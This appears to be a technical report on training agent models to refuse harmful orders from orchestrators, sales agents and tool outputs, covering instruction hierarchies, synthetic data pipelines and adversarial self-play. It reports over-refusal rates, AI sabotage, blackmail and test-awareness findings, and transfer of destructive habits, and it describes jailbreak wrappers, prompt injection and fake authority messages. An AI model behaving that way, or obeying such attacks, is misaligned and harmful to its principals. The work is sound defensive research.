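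A developer can close part of the gap by putting a safety policy in the system prompt, where it outranks the orchestrator. Hierarchy training makes such a policy more effective. In the safety tests by Guo and colleagues, the original GPT-5-Mini behaved unsafely 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the model that had IH-Challenge training and the policy in its prompt. But the hierarchy protects only against the harms that the policy covers, and only while the policy is in the prompt. A developer who gives each subagent a two-line system prompt, or lets the orchestrator write that prompt, loses this protection.

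The model's ordinary refusal training might still stop the order, but a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests from one source can fail to refuse them from another. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation of sensitive ones. They trained one version of each model on threats in user prompts alone, and another on threats in both user prompts and tool outputs. On the researchers' own test of malicious tools, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0 before training, 10.9 after training on user threats alone and 94.6 after training on both. The smaller model scored 0, 44.8 and 92.5. The test and the training data came largely from the same generator, so scores above 90 probably overstate how well the models would handle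 unfamiliar attacks.

User-only training even made the larger model less safe on InjecAgent, a public prompt injection benchmark, raising its score from 12.4 to 51.4 (lower is safer). Adding tool threats to the training data reduced that score to 3.0, but it also lowered the same model's score on a public test of user-side threats from 88.8 to 43.5 (higher is safer). After adding a source of threats to the training data, a developer should retest the model on threats from all the earlier sources.

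### Training the same refusal for every sender

The most direct way to train source-invariant refusal would reuse the design of the source-swap test: the developer trains the model to respond to every version of a harmful request as it responds to the safest one. If π₀ is the model before training and the user's version is the safest, a suitable loss is

$$L_{\text{inv}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid q,\ \text{user})} \sum_{s \ne \text{user}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q, s)$$

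The original model writes a refusal y to the user's version of a request. The loss is small when the model being trained gives that same refusal a high probability on the versions from the orchestrator, the sales agent and other sources. For each source, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the original model's answers to the user and the new model's answers to that source. The loss therefore rises as those answers diverge.

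The developer must first discard every harmful request that the original model carried out for the user, because training on it would teach the model to carry it out for everyone. This could leave very little data in agent format, since some models refuse few harmful requests once they have tools. The developer could then take the refusals from plain chat versions of the requests, which the same models mostly refuse.

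For harmless requests, however, the target response should depend on the source. The model should carry out the orchestrator's request and treat the sales agent's as an offer. If the loss also covered harmless requests, the model would learn to take orders from the sales agent as readily as from the orchestrator, or to ignore both.

The nearest tested method is consistency training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak text, such as an instruction to play a character who never refuses. They kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then fine-tuned the model, for one pass through the data, to answer each wrapped request with the refusal it had given to the plain one.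 This is the same loss as above, except that the added jailbreak text replaces the change of sender.

They compared it with several alternatives. Activation consistency training teaches the model to have similar internal activity on the two prompts, rather than to give similar responses. Direct preference optimization raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on refusals from an older model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns show the share of jailbreaks that worked, and the last two show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

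| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistency, on responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistency, on activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Consistency training on responses nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Irpan and colleagues had not included examples of harmless requests to answer in the training data, and they expect that adding some would help. The two harmless test sets have only 86 and 105 requests, so the refusal rates are rough.

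Much of the gain seems to come from refusal training in general, since training on the older model's refusals achieved most of it too. On the small model Gemma 3 4B, training on those refusals worked better than consistency training. It cut successful attacks on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for consistency training, but the model then answered fewer harmless requests. The main practical advantage of consistency training is that the model supplies its own target responses, so the targets change when a developer changes the refusal policy and retrains the model on it.

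Extending this training from varied jailbreak text to varied senders would raise problems that these experiments don't address. Training on responses rewards the same words for every sender, but a refusal to the manager can give reasons that a rival's sales agent shouldn't see. Reinforcement learning that scores only whether the model took the harmful action would let the wording vary. Matching activations would push the model to process a request the same way whoever sent it, but applying the hierarchy depends on who sent it. None of the training studies above tested refusals across agent senders, so the method remains a proposal for messages between agents. Irpan and colleagues varied the text around the request but not the sender, and Sha and colleagues left multi-agent systems to future work.

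### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat instructions. Anthropic recognizes three kinds of principal for Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Its January 2026 constitution applies these categories to agents according to their role, so the orchestrator is a principal for the ordering subagent, but the supplier's sales agent is not.

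The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigned authority mainly by message type. System messages had the most authority, followed by developer messages and then user messages. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text had none unless a higher-ranked instruction gave them some. The application sets each message's type, so an orchestrator's assignment in the user turn would have a user's authority, while a subagent's report in a tool result would have none by default.

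OpenAI softened that last rule slightly in the same version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a model placing an order can fill in the delivery address that a supplier's form asks for. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a later version of the document, dated October 29, 2026, which is organized around five values and has new guidance on human oversight and side effects, so the 2025 ranks may not be OpenAI's latest guidance on other agents.

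The two approaches give different results when software puts an outside agent's message in the user turn, as the Agent2Agent protocol permits. Under the 2025 ranks, plain text in a user message carried a user's authority, so the developer had to mark the sales agent's words as quoted or untrusted. Under Anthropic's rule, the sales agent is still not a principal, but the model has to infer this from context. A careful developer would label the sender in software and also train the model to recognize the sender's role.

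OpenAI's 2025 text also contained a layer of "root" rules that worked like the starting set N. No system message, developer or user could override them. They were mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm or break the law. A false declaration of purpose would normally fall under the prohibition on breaking the law, whoever asked for it. The text described intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully match it.

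### When harm depends on who asks

The same action can be harmful when one person takes it and legitimate when another does, which is the best objection to refusing everyone alike. A licensed laboratory may buy a restricted chemical that a private person may not, and a security tester may attack a company's network if they have a contract to do so. A model that treated both chemical buyers alike would have to refuse the laboratory or supply the private person.

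The rule can allow for this if the harm judgment takes in verified context. Write v for the facts that the model or its software has confirmed. The model should then refuse a request equally often from any two sources when v is the same for both:

$$r_\theta(q, v, s) = r_\theta(q, v, s')$$

The set N now depends on v, so a confirmed license can move an order from harmful to harmless. A fact is verified if the sender couldn't simply have made it up. A license record in a database the sender cannot edit would qualify, but a sentence attributed to the safety officer would not. Unsupported claims seem to influence models, as the planner's claim of approval did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

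Only facts that change whether the action does harm, such as a license, should be included in v. Otherwise the rule could let the sender's identity affect the decision, since software can confirm that too. The orchestrator's rank should be left out because a false declaration deceives the authorities just as much when the request comes from a trusted agent.

Hierarchy training helps somewhat against false claims of authority. Guo and colleagues tested attacks that inserted a fake system message granting the attacker authority, and the trained model resisted them better than the original did, even though its training hadn't included these attacks. The software also has to label messages correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that training makes models give more weight to whatever carries a privileged label, so a message wrongly given that label gains influence it shouldn't have.

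When the model can't confirm a fact itself, it can ask for confirmation. Sha and colleagues trained this behavior in a simulated environment that answered each confirmation request with a random yes or no. The model earned the reward only if it asked and then acted on the answer. In a multi-agent system, the answer has to come from somebody other than the sender, or a misled orchestrator would approve its own request. Some subagents will have no record to check and nobody else to ask, so they will have to turn down some legitimate orders, whatever loss function is used to train them.

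### Four messages to the ordering subagent

The table applies the rules separately and together. The system prompt limits the subagent to approved suppliers and contains no safety policy.

| Message | Hierarchy alone | Refusal rule alone | Harm first, then authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator: buy ten liters of acetone at the lowest price | Buy it | No objection | Buy it |
| Orchestrator: buy a restricted chemical and declare a false purpose | Buy it | Refuse | Refuse |
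| Sales agent: change the order to a fifty-liter drum | Treat it as an offer | No objection | Treat it as an offer |
| Orchestrator: buy the restricted chemical for its real purpose, which the safety officer has approved | Buy it | Refuse unless a record confirms the approval | Look for the record, and buy only if it exists |

The sales agent's message shows why a refusal rule can't replace the hierarchy. Buying a larger drum of acetone harms nobody, so the refusal rule wouldn't stop the subagent from spending five times as much as it should. The hierarchy leaves the decision to the orchestrator.

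For the approved purchase, the subagent needs access to the laboratory's records. Without that access, it should ask the manager or the safety officer directly, because the orchestrator may be repeating something it read on the doctored page.

When the ordering subagent refuses because of the false declaration, it should tell the manager as well as the orchestrator, if the software lets it. Arora and colleagues found that orchestrators sometimes gave a refused job to another subagent, so the order may still go through if only the orchestrator knows about the refusal.

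## Building training data from conversations between agents

After deciding how the ordering subagent should respond to its orchestrator, a sales agent and a doctored web page, the developer produces examples of those responses. The developer first chooses the agents' roles and the system's design, writes scenario seeds (short descriptions of a situation), and has models act them out. The developer then changes who makes each request, adds a similar harmless case for every harmful one, and labels the right response. Finally, the developer filters the results, removes anything close to a test item, and mixes in examples of ordinary work. Nobody seems to have published a test of this whole procedure on requests between agents, so the evidence for each step comes from narrower experiments, most of them on tools or chats.

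### The nearest tested recipe

The confirm-or-refuse training by Sha and colleagues comes closest, because it labels threats from both user prompts and tools. A prompt can be benign, malicious or sensitive. A sensitive prompt has an innocent purpose but calls for a risky action, such as deleting a directory. Tools get the same three labels. A malicious tool returns text that steers the agent toward a risky action, and a sensitive tool controls something like files or payments. DeepSeek-671B wrote 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs from a few examples. A filter removed known injection patterns, forbidden keywords and near-duplicates. The researchers then spot-checked the remainder and balanced the classes.

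The model practiced in a sandbox, a program that intercepts each tool call, runs it and returns the result. The reward was a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{label}}$$

The format term is 1 if the response ends properly and closes its reasoning tags, and 0 otherwise. The other term depends on the label.

| Case | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Benign prompt | A valid tool call, with no request for confirmation |
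| Malicious prompt | No tool call, and an answer that a trained classifier recognizes as a refusal |
| Sensitive prompt | A request for confirmation, then the action after a yes and no action after a no |
| Malicious tool output | The same as for a sensitive prompt |

Sha and colleagues added the classifier because a model rewarded only for leaving out the tool-call tag kept trying to call tools without the tag. The last row has a weakness because the simulated user answers at random, and after a yes the model is rewarded for taking the action that the malicious tool was meant to trigger. That reward is defensible when a real user has reviewed the action. But no approval makes a false declaration of purpose acceptable, so the label for that case has to be refusal.

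The last section gave the results for malicious tools. The table adds the 14-billion-parameter model's scores on user prompts and harmless tasks (higher is better). BFCL is a public test of whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments.

| Test | No defense | Prompt guard | Trained on user threats | Trained on user and tool threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, own test | 5.6 | 64.9 | 97.3 | 99.2 |
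| Sensitive prompts, own test | 0 | 40.6 | 99.7 | 86.2 |
| Harmless tasks, own test | 75.0 | 4.3 | 92.5 | 94.6 |
| Harmless tasks, BFCL | 95.5 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Harmless tasks, BFCL-Live | 74.8 | 32.9 | 32.2 | 42.2 |

This model lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, although the paper's text says that general performance did not fall significantly. The smaller model lost 4 and 21 points. Scores on the researchers' own harmless tasks rose, probably because those tasks resemble the training data, so a developer who tested only on them would have missed the losses.

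Tool outputs are also a poor substitute for conversations with agents. A tool returns one result per call, whereas a sales agent can answer a refusal with a new argument, a lower price or a claim that the manager has already agreed. Unlike a tool, an orchestrator has authority over the model. A model trained only on malicious tool outputs might learn to distrust every instruction from software, including the orchestrator's ordinary assignments.

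### Existing data from real agent conversations

Some recent datasets contain conversations between agents, but most are tests. In *ConVerse* (2025), a personal assistant deals with outside service providers in travel, real estate and insurance. It has 12 user profiles and 864 attacks placed inside plausible conversation. Across seven models, privacy attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) provides 19 scenarios and varies how much the agents trust one another. A developer could train on either dataset, but could then no longer use it to test the model.

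Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on live interactions between two copies of the model. The copies solve separate tasks over several rounds, and after each round they accept or reject each other's work. They should accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log, but a limit on message length keeps the log from arriving. Because the partner's work is usually correct, the feedback keeps marking rejections as wrong, and the agents gradually start accepting without evidence. The training reward ignored that feedback and deducted a point only when an agent accepted without a log. Luo and colleagues also trained on rounds in which the log could arrive and a correct verdict earned a point, so that the model wouldn't learn to reject everything. After fewer than 200 training interactions, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without evidence fell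 from 65.0% to 1.0% on new task sequences. A trained agent also kept rejecting when its partner was an untrained copy.

This is good evidence that a small amount of agent-to-agent data can change how a model treats another agent, though the behavior was approving unchecked work rather than obeying harmful requests. It doesn't show that the data had to come from agents, because the paper's ablation removed the reward for solving the agent's own task but kept the interactions.

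Two papers compare joint training with a simpler alternative, but neither shows whether joint training better teaches agents to refuse harmful orders from other agents. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), agents trained separately and then combined solved 16% of a planning test, compared with 96% for agents trained together, but this measures task success rather than refusals. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trained a conversation agent and a feedback agent together for safety and got worse results when it froze the conversation agent. Its agents cooperate to answer one user, and neither receives a harmful order from the other.

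The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. A developer could train three copies of a model on the same requests and equal amounts of text, presenting the requests as chats to one copy, as tool results to another and as agent conversations to the third. The developer could then run the source-swap test on all three.

### Choosing roles and writing seeds

The roles should come from the system the model will work in, plus a few others it might encounter. For the ordering subagent, these include an orchestrator, a fellow subagent and an outside agent with rival interests. The training set should also cover more than one system design, because in earlier experiments the same model could be more or less safe depending on how the agents were connected. A model trained on too few designs will refuse reliably in those designs but fail to refuse when the same message arrives by another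 route.

The training conversations should also vary the trained model's name. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage test when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. A subagent whose system prompt calls it "Procurement Agent 3" may also misbehave more often.

Writing the seeds by hand gives people more control, while having a model write them produces more seeds. Ying and colleagues combined the two methods for their 49 delegation tasks. They wrote a few concrete malicious goals in each of seven risk categories and gave each to GPT-4o as an example for writing tasks with different goals. A judge model removed vague or duplicate tasks, and human experts checked that each remaining task was clearly malicious. To get variety, Anthropic has Claude list about a hundred types of document, split each into subtypes, and write several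 documents per subtype together so that it can avoid repeating itself.

Seeds that closely resemble the developer's own safety tests can make a model look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of scenarios modeled on their tests for blackmail and sabotage. Misbehavior became less frequent in those tests but not in a separate automated audit. Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data.

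### Acting out the conversations

Next, models write the conversations by playing the roles. If one model plays them all, the orchestrator and the sales agent will sound alike. If one model always plays the attacker, the trained model can learn to refuse messages written in that model's style instead of harmful requests. Using several model families and rotating them through the roles reduces both problems.

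A simple check is to delete the request from each conversation and train a small classifier on the partner's remaining words. If the classifier can still tell harmful cases from harmless ones, so can the model. Even closely related models can differ clearly in their wording. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), a classifier that used only word counts perfectly separated plans written by a fine-tuned model from plans written by the original model.

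Synthetic conversations also have recognizable patterns. In its instructions for rewriting its data, Anthropic criticizes system prompts that start with "You are", users who introduce themselves by name, and messages that are too long and well organized. It bans the surnames Chen and Johnson, among others. It also warns against system prompts that say the model has tools it doesn't have, because the model then rejects the premise and the example teaches it nothing about safety.

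A model may notice that a scenario is artificial even when a human reviewer would not. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran a simulated research project 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 runs, and no model from another company did so in more than 2. Gemini committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, so recognition had no clear effect in that case. During training, however, a model that can spot artificial scenarios may learn to refuse only in them. Building the conversations around logs from real systems, with private details removed, should make this less likely. If the trained model refuses less often in replayed real logs than in new synthetic conversations, the training data probably wasn't realistic enough.

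### Changing the source and adding twins

The developer now stops each conversation just before the request and inserts the same request from each of the four sources in the source-swap test. If anything else changes with the source, the model can learn to respond to that instead. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses 2,304 prompts to compare chat with tool use, keeping each scenario and its intent constant. But only the tool prompts name specific tools, so the wording changes along with the setting. That can be reasonable in a test of realistic use, but in training data it could teach the model to react to the wording.

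Each harmful request also needs a harmless version that differs as little as possible. For example, a request that the subagent declare a false purpose for a restricted chemical can be paired with a request that it declare the true purpose, along with a license record. Without these pairs, the model can learn to refuse whenever a restricted chemical comes up, even in legitimate orders.

The right response then depends on both the source and the version.

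| Source | Harmful version | Harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Refuse and offer a lawful alternative | Place the order |
| Orchestrator | Refuse and tell the manager | Place the order |
| Tool result | Ignore the instruction and report it | Use the facts and continue the assigned task |
| Sales agent | Decline briefly | Treat it as an offer |

The model should follow the message's instruction in only two of these eight cells, so a model that never followed its latest instruction would behave acceptably in most of the data. The developer should count how often the trained model places the two orders it should place, because an overall accuracy score could hide a sharp drop in those two cells.

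### Refusals with and without reasons

A label can consist of the refusal alone or include the reasons for it. The best evidence on which to use comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who placed Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not use them. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehavior in the tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added system prompt that asked the model, for example, to be transparent and weigh its obligations, and deleted that prompt before training. The model acted equally well in the new transcripts but explained the ethical considerations more often. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%.

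Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, which had brought the misbehavior rate to about 1%. In the last step of making the chats, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

The added system prompts may have improved the responses in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. The tests also didn't measure refusals of other agents' requests. But the effect was large and appeared in two kinds of data, which is enough to make refusals with reasons the better default. A developer can test this choice by labeling the same conversations with and without reasons for the refusals, then training a model on each set.

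When the model refuses a request in an agent conversation, the reasons it gives should concern the harm. "The declaration would be false" applies no matter who sends the request, but "I can't accept this from an agent" teaches the model that the same request might be fine from a person. The model should give the full explanation to the manager or orchestrator, not to a sales agent.

### Filtering, and what filters miss

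A filter should remove mislabeled responses, such as a polite refusal followed by the harmful tool call. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used a small safety model to check whether each response recognized the unsafe part of the task, avoided the unsafe call and still finished the harmless part. The filter kept 28,705 of 32,787 examples, and training on this smaller set produced a safer model than training on the full set.

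Filters work less well when the problem comes from the model that wrote the data. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate roughly 1,000 sequences of tool calls, some of which included hostile acts such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the sequences. The table shows how often Llama leaked confidential information in an unrelated test.

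| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Sequences with hostile acts | 24.9% |
| The same sequences with those acts removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the hostile acts made no difference, but starting from harmless instructions helped considerably. The leaking test used a single prompt, so the exact rates may not carry over to others. Given these results, a developer making twins should edit the incoming request and have a well-behaved model write the response from scratch, which is safer than deleting the bad parts of a bad response. The training loss should cover only the new response, so that the model reads the attacker's messages but doesn't learn to imitate them.

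Dang and colleagues trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing a directory. They discarded every plan that mentioned anything like deletion and trained a student model on the rest. Across 100 ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, did so 6.9% of the time. In a simulation that carried out the tool calls, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Results in the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

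An auditor model that read the filtered plans removed only 1 of 1,200, and the problem remained. The filtering itself may have helped transmit the habit. In the three runs, the filter discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the unsafe teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the remaining plans covered a different mix of tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger models passed on the habit even when the filter kept most of their data. But a high rejection rate is a reason to replace the generating model.

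These results extend research on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model told to love cats continued lists of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers named cats as its favorite animal more often. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. The effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged this addition, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setup, a student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training.

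Other work suggests that the effect is real but uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the animal result but found that transfer varied across traits, tasks and models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student share a base model, though broad prompts can carry a trait between different models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether the effect's dependence on LoRA is an artifact or part of how the effect works. Dixit used LoRA, as did Dang and colleagues, so their findings may not apply to full fine-tuning. However, many developers use LoRA, and *PROVE* also used it for training.

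Reinforcement learning doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's scores passed on its preferences in some of 48 setups. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model, which is a reason to take the judge from another model family.

No known filter guarantees clean data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a training penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. A developer can also have the model being trained write its own refusals, as in the paired-source loss, so that they don't pass on another model's habits. Whatever the method, the developer should train several times with different random seeds and test each resulting model for behavior unrelated to the data, such as leaking secrets or deleting files.

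### Splitting 4,000 examples by seed

Suppose the developer has 500 seeds, each with four sources and two versions:

$$500 \times 4 \times 2 = 4{,}000 \text{ examples}$$

Each seed produces a family of eight closely related examples. If the developer shuffled all 4,000 and put 60% in the training set, the chance that a given test example had at least one relative in training would be about

$$1 - 0.4^{7} \approx 99.8\%$$

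The model could then do well on the test by remembering the scenario. The developer should therefore split the seeds first and generate the examples afterward.

| Set | Seeds | Examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 300 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Validation | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| Test | 150 | 1,200 | 600 |

The test set is large because the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the number of seeds, not the number of examples. If the model never does the harmful thing on the 150 test seeds, whichever source asks, the failure rate per seed is below about 2.0% with 95% confidence. With 50 seeds, the bound would be 5.8%.

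Seeds can be related too. If a model wrote the 500 seeds as variants of 100 handwritten ones, all five versions of each must stay in the same set. The test would then have only 30 independent families and a bound of 9.5%. Training examples taken from the same conversation must also stay together. *TRACE* (2026), which trains on multi-turn attacks, turns a conversation of T turns into T training examples, each ending at a different turn. It uses 180 of its 300 harmful behaviors for training and validation and the other 120 for the final test, so examples of one behavior are never split between the two groups.

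Before training, the developer should check every seed against the public benchmarks planned for testing, comparing both shared phrases and similarity of meaning. If one example matches a test item, the developer must remove every example made from the same seed. A missed duplicate usually shows up as a higher score on that benchmark than on newly written scenarios of the same kind.

### Mixing in ordinary work

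Safety examples should be mixed with ordinary tasks, or the model may refuse too readily. But the ordinary data can cause the same problem. In a sample of public agent data, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found about 780 examples with phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that". A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered mix answered 374 test prompts without calling a tool, and in 255 of those answers it denied having a tool that it had just received. Developers should search the ordinary data for such phrases before using it.

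*AgentDoG 1.5* tested the mixture by combining its safety data with 50,000 harmless tool-use examples, roughly two for every safety example, and training Qwen3.5-4B on the result. AgentDojo and AgentDyn measure whether an agent completes ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces.

| Training data | AgentHarm refusals | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
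| None | 28.4% | 77.2% | 49.4% | 76.0% |
| Harmless only | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% | 83.2% |
| Harmless + unfiltered safety | 62.5% | 38.5% | 6.1% | 78.7% |
| Harmless + filtered safety | 75.0% | 42.5% | 6.1% | 81.1% |

Training on the harmless data alone halved the number of tasks completed on both workplace tests, so adding harmless examples doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its ordinary abilities. The safety data caused a further large drop on AgentDyn, which filtering did not fix. BFCL scores rose for every trained version and so did not reflect these losses.

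At the same ratio, the developer would mix the 2,400 training examples with about 4,200 ordinary ones. For the ordering subagent, the ordinary examples should include long purchasing jobs in which agents delegate, bargain and complete the order, since short tool-use examples evidently don't protect performance on longer work. The developer can then train versions of the model at several ratios and compare how many full jobs each completes.

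## Training against attackers that adapt

An attacker can keep revising a message until it works, while a training set stops changing once training begins. If the ordering subagent refuses to declare a false purpose, a hostile sales agent can reword the request and try again. Adversarial training prepares a model for this by updating the attacks during training to exploit the model's current weaknesses. Researchers usually set this up as a game between two language models, an attacker that writes the attacks and a defender that has to stay safe and still do its work. In most of these games the attacker imitates a person or a tool, and only a few put the attack in another agent's message.

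### How a fixed attack set can leave a new weakness

Suppose an attacker can trick the ordering subagent into making a false declaration in two ways. In attack A, the attacker claims that the safety officer has approved the wording. In attack B, the attacker presents the false purpose as correcting a typing error. The table gives invented scores for four habits the subagent could learn. Each score covers a day with ordinary orders and one type of attack. The score is 1 if the subagent does the ordinary work and never makes the false declaration, 0 if it avoids the false declaration but does no work, and −1 if it makes the false declaration.

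| Habit | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any order that mentions an approval | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse any order that corrects a form | −1 | 1 |
| Check the stated purpose against the laboratory's records | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse every order | 0 | 0 |

Checking the records scores only 0.6 because it delays some ordinary work.

In one round of training on attack A alone, the subagent tries each habit once, and the average score is 0.15. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that beat the average more likely, in proportion to the difference. This comparison within a group of attempts is the core of GRPO, an algorithm that several of the methods below use. Refusing any mention of an approval beats the average by 0.85 and checking the records beats it by 0.45, so the first habit gains more and eventually takes over. The subagent then gets a perfect score when tested on attack A, but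 attack B works every time. If the developer retrains on B alone, the second habit takes over and A works again.

When attacks A and B are equally common, the first two habits average 0, and only checking the records beats the group average. It remains the best habit as long as each attack makes up more than 20% of the mix. An attacker that adapts tends to produce such a mix, because it switches to B when A stops working.

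In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. They trained Qwen3.5-9B against fixed injection templates with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 13.1% to 5.0% with the first algorithm and to 6.2% with the second. But when the attacker could revise its injections after seeing what the agent did, its success rate fell only from 41.3% to 31.0% with the first and to 39.8% with the second.

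### The minimax objective and what an equilibrium guarantees

Write a for an attack, y for the defender's response, and r(a, y) for the defender's reward, which is −1 if the response is harmful and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The attacker's reward is the negative of this, which makes the game zero-sum. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,y)\big]$$

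Here π_A and π_D are the attacker's and defender's policies, the probabilities with which they write each message. The defender finds its best reply to any given attacker, and the attacker looks for the mix of attacks that gives that reply the lowest score. In the example above, an even mix of A and B holds the subagent to a score of 0.6.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither side can improve by changing its own. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that at an equilibrium of this game the defender responds safely to every possible message. If some message still drew a harmful response, an attacker could hold the defender to −1 by always sending it, so the defender could score no more than −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could score 0 or more by refusing everything. It could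 therefore improve by changing its own policy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. Unlike testing, the result also covers messages that the attacker never sent.

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given message, but deployed models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score for each message is at least 0. If safe answers to some message score 1 and the equilibrium attacker doesn't send that message, a defender could answer it harmfully half the time and still average 0.

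Real training departs from the theorem in other ways too. Liu, Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, which can be wrong. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of input the attacker can send, so if it can send only single user messages, an orchestrator's assignment that arrives after five tool calls isn't covered. And the proof requires a response that is always safe. In chat, the model can refuse, but an ordering subagent may have placed half an order before it notices the false declaration, and refusing at that point may not be safe.

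The game is often not zero-sum either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues add rewards for following a format and for keeping the original intent of a request, and treat these as approximate constraints on an otherwise zero-sum game. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that such games are never really zero-sum, because the two sides' goals aren't exact opposites. In CoER, for example, when a well-formed attack fails, the attacker always earns 0.05, but the defender earns 1 if it finished the user's task and −0.2 if it didn't.

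### Four training methods

Liu, Jiang and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. Three other methods are useful comparisons: those in *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), and WaltzRL, from *The Alignment Waltz*.

| Method | Who trains | What adapts | Size of models | Whom the attacker imitates at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | Attacker and defender | 3 to 14 billion parameters | A human user |
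| Evo-MARL | Three task agents with shared weights | Defenders, and a pool of attack prompts | 1.5 and 3 billion | Another agent or a human user |
| AgentSafeEvo | Separate attacker and defender | Attacker and defender | 8 billion | A human user or a tool |
| WaltzRL | A conversation agent and a feedback agent | Both agents, but not the attacks | 8 billion | A human user |

### One model on both sides

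A training round in Self-RedTeam goes as follows.

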